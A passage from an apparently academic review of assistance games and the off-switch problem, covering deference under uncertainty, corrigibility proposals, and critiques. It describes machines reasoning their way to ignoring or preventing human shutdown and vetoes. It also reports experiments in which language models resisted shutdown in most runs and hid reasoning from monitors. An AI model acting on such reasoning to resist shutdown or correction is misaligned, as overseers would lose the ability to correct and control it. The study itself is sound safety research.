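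The researchers first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but it learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the person's next moves and the rewards, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan. The researchers tested each assistant with a simulated person in 1,000 episodes, using houses that were not used in training.

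| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

In a study with real players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. The players rated it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks itself.

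This is strong evidence that a machine can act usefully even when it is extremely uncertain about a goal. But the player could see a finished plan of the house, so she didn't have to decide what she wanted during the game, and there was no second player who wanted a different house.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study what two players can guarantee when they start without a common language. In each round the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both get the same reward. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of strategies. Their algorithms run in reasonable time, and over many rounds they earn on average at least about 63 percent (1 − 1/*e*) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They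 prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists consider false.

In this model, preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the guarantee does not cover an assistant that changes what its user wants.

### Whom the papers cite

The 2016 paper opens with Wiener's warning and cites Kerr and economic work on employers and employees. Its proof that the game reduces to a simpler planning problem relies on a 2013 paper from a control journal. It does not cite Kalman, Howard, Keeney and Raiffa, or Chajewska's and Boutilier's work on elicitation. The 2017 paper cites work on financial risk for its cautious planning but nothing on inverse optimal control or decision analysis, although it describes using behavior as evidence about rewards as "far from new".

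Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call preference elicitation "an old problem in economics" and cite Boutilier and the economic literature on incomplete contracts. But the source they give for the quoted claim is a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. They do not cite Hitch, McKean or Keeney, who had written about poorly chosen criteria and omitted objectives.

Later authors have credited more of the earlier work. Laidlaw and colleagues name both Fern's group and Hadfield-Menell's as the originators of assistance games. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite team decision theory, which since the 1960s has studied people who share a payoff but know different things, but still date the mathematical modeling of AI assistance to "almost ten years ago". Fern's group had published its first model in 2007, and Chajewska's program for patients had appeared in 2000.

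The debt to economics is arguably smaller than it looks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted in 2016 that employees have desires of their own, whereas a designer who could write down the correct reward "could program it into an artificial agent". Maier and colleagues deny that this is possible with modern machine learning, because limits on data, computing power and models each leave a gap between the stated objective and what the trained system does. Engineers who used Kalman's equation did not have this problem, because the equation gave them the best control law for their weights and model.

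## Whether deference from uncertainty is new, 2016 to 2026

Russell's best-known claim for assistance games is that a machine unsure of its objective will let people switch it off. This is a form of deference, which here means leaving a decision to a person. A machine with almost any fixed objective has a reason to avoid shutdown because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined whether uncertainty about the objective removes that reason.

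### Act, stop or ask

In the game, a machine has one possible action. It can take the action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. If the action happens, both players receive *U*, the action's value to the person. Otherwise, both receive zero. The person knows *U*, while the machine has only a probability distribution over it.

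Acting is worth E[*U*] on average, and switching off is worth zero. A rational and informed person allows the action only when *U* is at least zero, so waiting is worth the average of whichever is larger, *U* or zero. That is never less than the value of either alternative:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Waiting is strictly better if the machine thinks the action might help and might harm.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average and stopping yields 0. Waiting yields 6, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer at rate *e*. She allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting yields

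0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This beats acting only if *e* is below 0.4.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In this example the machine tolerates a human error rate up to its own chance of being wrong. As it becomes more confident, it gains less by waiting and tolerates fewer mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise makes deference depend on the machine's confidence in its own decision and in the person's. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), in which the machine learns from preferences the person reports, proves that uncertainty is necessary for deference if the person's rationality is limited.

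It can be sensible for a machine to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. For adults, they assumed that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. In one version of their formula, a person misjudges an action that would gain or lose 10 points about 12 percent of the time, but one that would gain or lose 20 points less than 2 percent of the time. This assumption may be too generous, since important decisions are often hard.

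In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it had many options. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the machine as unsure as possible.

### Advice and vetoes

The central inequality in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' work was not new in 2016. They call their reasoning "exactly analogous to the theorem of non-negative expected value of information", which is Good's theorem about free information. In their case, the decision is whether to act, and the machine learns from the person's answer whether *U* is positive.

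The setting of the off-switch game was new in one important respect. The machine gets information from another agent's veto, which it could block, whereas Chajewska's and Boutilier's programs had no way to stop the user from rejecting their advice. The game is used to analyze whether the machine has an incentive to block the veto.

A veto also differs from advice. Suppose the machine is 95 percent sure that the action is good and the person errs 10 percent of the time. If her answer were only advice, the machine would act even after a "no", because the action would still have a 68 percent chance of being good. The advice would neither help nor harm. A binding veto would lower the expected payoff from 9 to 8.5. Good's theorem covers advice, but deference also requires assuming that the person decides well.

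Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that misunderstandings can also make deferring the worse choice, even if the person makes no mistakes. He adapts an example of Russell's in which an assistant considers booking a hotel. It thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user. On average, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant mishears the answer more than about 1.2 percent of the time, it does better to book without asking.

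The known exceptions to Good's theorem apply too, such as worst-case rules for choosing under imprecise probabilities. Neth adds that exact updating on evidence is computationally intractable, so a real machine should allow for the chance that it will update wrongly. A machine that does so may sometimes rationally refuse free information.

The person must also choose for reasons. If lightning or a random device switched the machine off, the shutdown would provide no information about *U*, so a machine that expected its action to help would do better to prevent the shutdown.

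### Delegation in firms

Economists had long studied when one party should let another decide. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) draws on two of the economists' models. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole showed in 1997 that delegation becomes attractive when the employee is well informed and shares the employer's aims. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that the best way to organize a firm depends on how much the two agree.

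An invented case shows the trade-off. The right budget for a project is equally likely to be $90,000 or $110,000, and the harm from a wrong budget is the square of the error in thousands of dollars. A director who can't tell which is right chooses $100,000, and the harm is 100. Her project manager knows the right figure but always adds $6,000, so the harm is only 36 if he decides, and she should let him. If he added $12,000, the harm would be 144, and she should decide herself.

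The off-switch game also sets one party's knowledge against the other's faults, but reverses the roles. The director starts with the authority to decide, which contracts and the law help her keep, and she chooses whether to give it away. In the game, the machine can already act and chooses whether to let a person decide. It has no bias like the manager's, because both players receive the same payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace any conflict to the fact that no one can write a reward that is right in every situation, much as economists trace disputes to incomplete contracts.

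Older delegation models assume that the employer knows the employee's bias. Herrmann and colleagues drop that assumption for AI and examine a person's choice of whether to delegate. Handing over every kind of decision requires near-perfect agreement between her values and the machine's. She must also trust its estimates completely, so that whenever she learns that it expects an option to be worth at least some amount, she expects the option to be worth at least that much too. Handing over one kind of decision can make sense with much less agreement if the machine knows enough more than she does. But a capable machine also has options that people lack, so it faces different decisions, and its success on the person's usual problems is incomplete evidence for deferring to it.

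### If the machine has the wrong model

Ryan Carey's objection concerns programming errors. In his example, from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) The person knows which value is right. There is a 10 percent chance that a sign error has changed the machine's two possible values for the risky action to 2 and 54.

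A machine with the error is still uncertain about what the person wants, but it would choose the risky action under either possibility. It therefore ignores any order to choose the safe action or shut down. In 5 percent of cases, the person loses 50 points as a result. Even if she gained the maximum of 2 points in every other case, her average would be −0.6.

If the programmers had instead hard-wired the machine to obey a shutdown order, the person could ask for the safe action and switch the machine off if it did something else. In nine cases out of ten she would get 1, and in the tenth she would get 0, for an average of 0.9. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately. He admits that this is not enough, because a faulty machine may still have an incentive to avoid the situations in which the module works. Compensating the machine for being shut down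 makes it indifferent to shutdown, but then even a tiny gain from avoiding shutdown can lead it to do so.

Any safety method can fail because of a bug, including Carey's module, but methods differ in how much has to be right. Engineers can check a few lines of code much more thoroughly than a probability distribution over everything people might want.

According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that if a person makes mistakes, a machine that acts on her underlying preferences can serve her better than one that follows her literal orders. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate over whether departing from orders in this way is desirable. It helps when the machine's model of the person is right and does harm when the model is wrong, and the machine has to use that same model to judge which is the case.

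Milli's group proposed a test in which the machine obeys for a trial period and goes on obeying permanently if its model fails to predict the person's orders. Carey replied that the test would miss some errors. A machine whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same can predict every order and still choose the bad one later.

### If the machine has nothing more to learn

Another difficulty, shown in the last row of the table above, is that a machine that learns enough to be certain gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect judge. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this undermines deference based on uncertainty, and that the effect can begin before the machine finishes learning. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as one that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization associated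 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, made in reply to Russell's group.

In Arbital's example, a machine starts with three equally likely candidates for the right objective. It begins to pursue the first, sees its programmers move to switch it off, and concludes that one of the other two must be right. The following values are invented.

| Choice | Expected value by the right objective |
|---|---|
| Compromise between the two remaining objectives | 40 |
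| Shut down and leave people to pursue what they want | 60 |
| Keep running, learn which objective is right, then pursue it | 90 |

A machine that is uncertain about its objective does better to shut down than to guess, but better still to learn more about the objective first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation. In their game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about the objective, and they warned that other sources might weaken the machine's incentive to keep its off switch.

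A machine has no reason to defer to people if their behavior reveals nothing about the right objective. If designers gave it uncertainty that no observation could resolve, it would average over the remaining possible objectives and act as if it had a fixed one.

Defenders of Russell's approach can reply that if the machine has learned correctly, the 90 is real and shutting the machine down would be a mistake by the person's own standards. The danger would then come only from learning the wrong thing, which is Carey's objection again. The reply is sound, but people want an off switch largely in case the machine has learned the wrong thing. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior cannot identify a person's objective without assumptions about how she chooses, so such a mistake is a serious possibility. Uncertainty may still produce useful deference while the machine has much left to learn.

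### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player private information. In one example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

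| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. She should refuse on version 1.0, where running it is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an overall average of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. A perfectly rational person would therefore prefer an assistant that sometimes acts without giving her a chance to stop it.

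Garber and colleagues prove that if one player knows everything the other knows, that player can make every decision without reducing either's payoff. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can, oddly, make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a person who sees only the first digit of the version number gets an average payoff of 1 from an assistant that always asks. If she sees the full number, the best average payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant then asks about only one of the two types of code.

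As in Good's theorem, more information never lowers the best payoff the pair can achieve. But more information can reduce how often the machine defers, so designers cannot assume that machines will be more obedient to better-informed people. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions that would guarantee proper shutdown in an assistance game, including that the machine knows what the person has observed and that the person never asks for shutdown unnecessarily.

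The pair could do better still if the assistant told the person which type of code it had. She could then allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. The assistant could then always defer, but only if it can convey everything relevant and she can understand it.

### Putting obedience first

Other researchers have looked for deference that does not depend on the machine's uncertainty. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, a machine learns from rewards when to ask and when to act.

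Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a machine five utilities in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart, and the task reward limited enough, that success at the task can never outweigh disobedience. In Garber's one-step game, this machine always waits. If it could say nothing about the code, the pair would average 1 rather than 7/4 in the file example. Nayebi allows truthful messages, which could raise the average to 2. He also proves that obedience alone does not ensure a good result, since people can approve harmful actions. His guarantees weaken as errors in the learned utilities grow, and a large enough error could defeat them.

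Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also rank a shutdown instruction above every task. If obeying were worth 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 could outweigh it, but under a strict ranking no task can. Goal programmers had used strict rankings for decades and knew that a lower goal matters only when plans tie on the higher ones. Such ties are common here because a machine can usually work in many ways without disobeying an instruction.

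Benavoli and colleagues also want machines to allow for incomplete preferences, in which a person neither prefers one of two options nor considers them equally good. People who train language models usually have to choose between two answers even if they cannot compare them. Someone who picks at random will contradict herself and look irrational. In the first numerical example, the machine would stop consulting a person who appeared to be wrong half the time, because the limit is 40 percent.

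Elliott Thornley uses incomplete preferences in the machine itself. His earlier paper, *The shutdown problem* (2024), proves that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown. He proposes a machine that has preferences only between runs of equal length. It tries to do well in however many steps it has, without preferring more steps or fewer. This differs from Carey's indifferent machine, because a small advantage to one run does not make Thornley's machine prefer it to a run of a different length. *The Veto Variable* notes that the approach requires no uncertainty about the objective.

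Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained programs to behave this way in simple grid games, with nearly perfect results by their own measures. But the programs also forgo the benefits of running longer. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 99. A program that chooses each length half the time collects 50 coins on average, while an ordinary program takes the long run and collects 99. Both score perfectly on Cullen's measure of usefulness, which compares each run only with the best run of the same length.

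Hudson (2026) argues in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the off-switch result requires a machine that is already trying to serve the person, which is a hard problem in itself. Hudson's method starts from almost any goal. Whether or not the machine refuses changes to its goal, it receives the reward it would expect if it refused them all, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. The machine then gains nothing by resisting, and otherwise chooses the same actions as before. The method worked in grid games, and a version written into prompts made language models much less likely to hide their reasoning from a monitor. Hudson notes that blocking changes must leave the machine at least slightly worse off, or it would have no reason to prefer keeping them possible.

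### Doubts about the problem

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions whether anyone has shown that machines would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. He accepts that staying on helps with many goals, but argues that a machine may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that a catastrophe would defeat many of them.

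He finds the experimental evidence limited. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that continuing would lead to shutdown. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Telling them to allow shutdown cut this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated the behavior in three leading models. The three most resistant models in Schlatter's study all date from 2025, and nothing harmful was at stake in the task, so the results are weak evidence for or against a catastrophe.

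Thorstad also argues that Thornley's theorem describes what a machine prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. He compares the machine to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and a machine that cares about people should respond to it. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning, so Thorstad's argument also depends on the machine caring about people and understanding the request. Thorstad thinks that anyone who expects resistance has to show that a machine would fail badly in at least one of these respects, since an imperfectly aligned machine need not be indifferent to catastrophe.

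His criticism does not settle how likely such a failure is, but it affects which precautions are worth taking. He calls the coins that Cullen's programs give up a "safety tax" and thinks developers should know more about when and why machines resist shutdown before accepting it.
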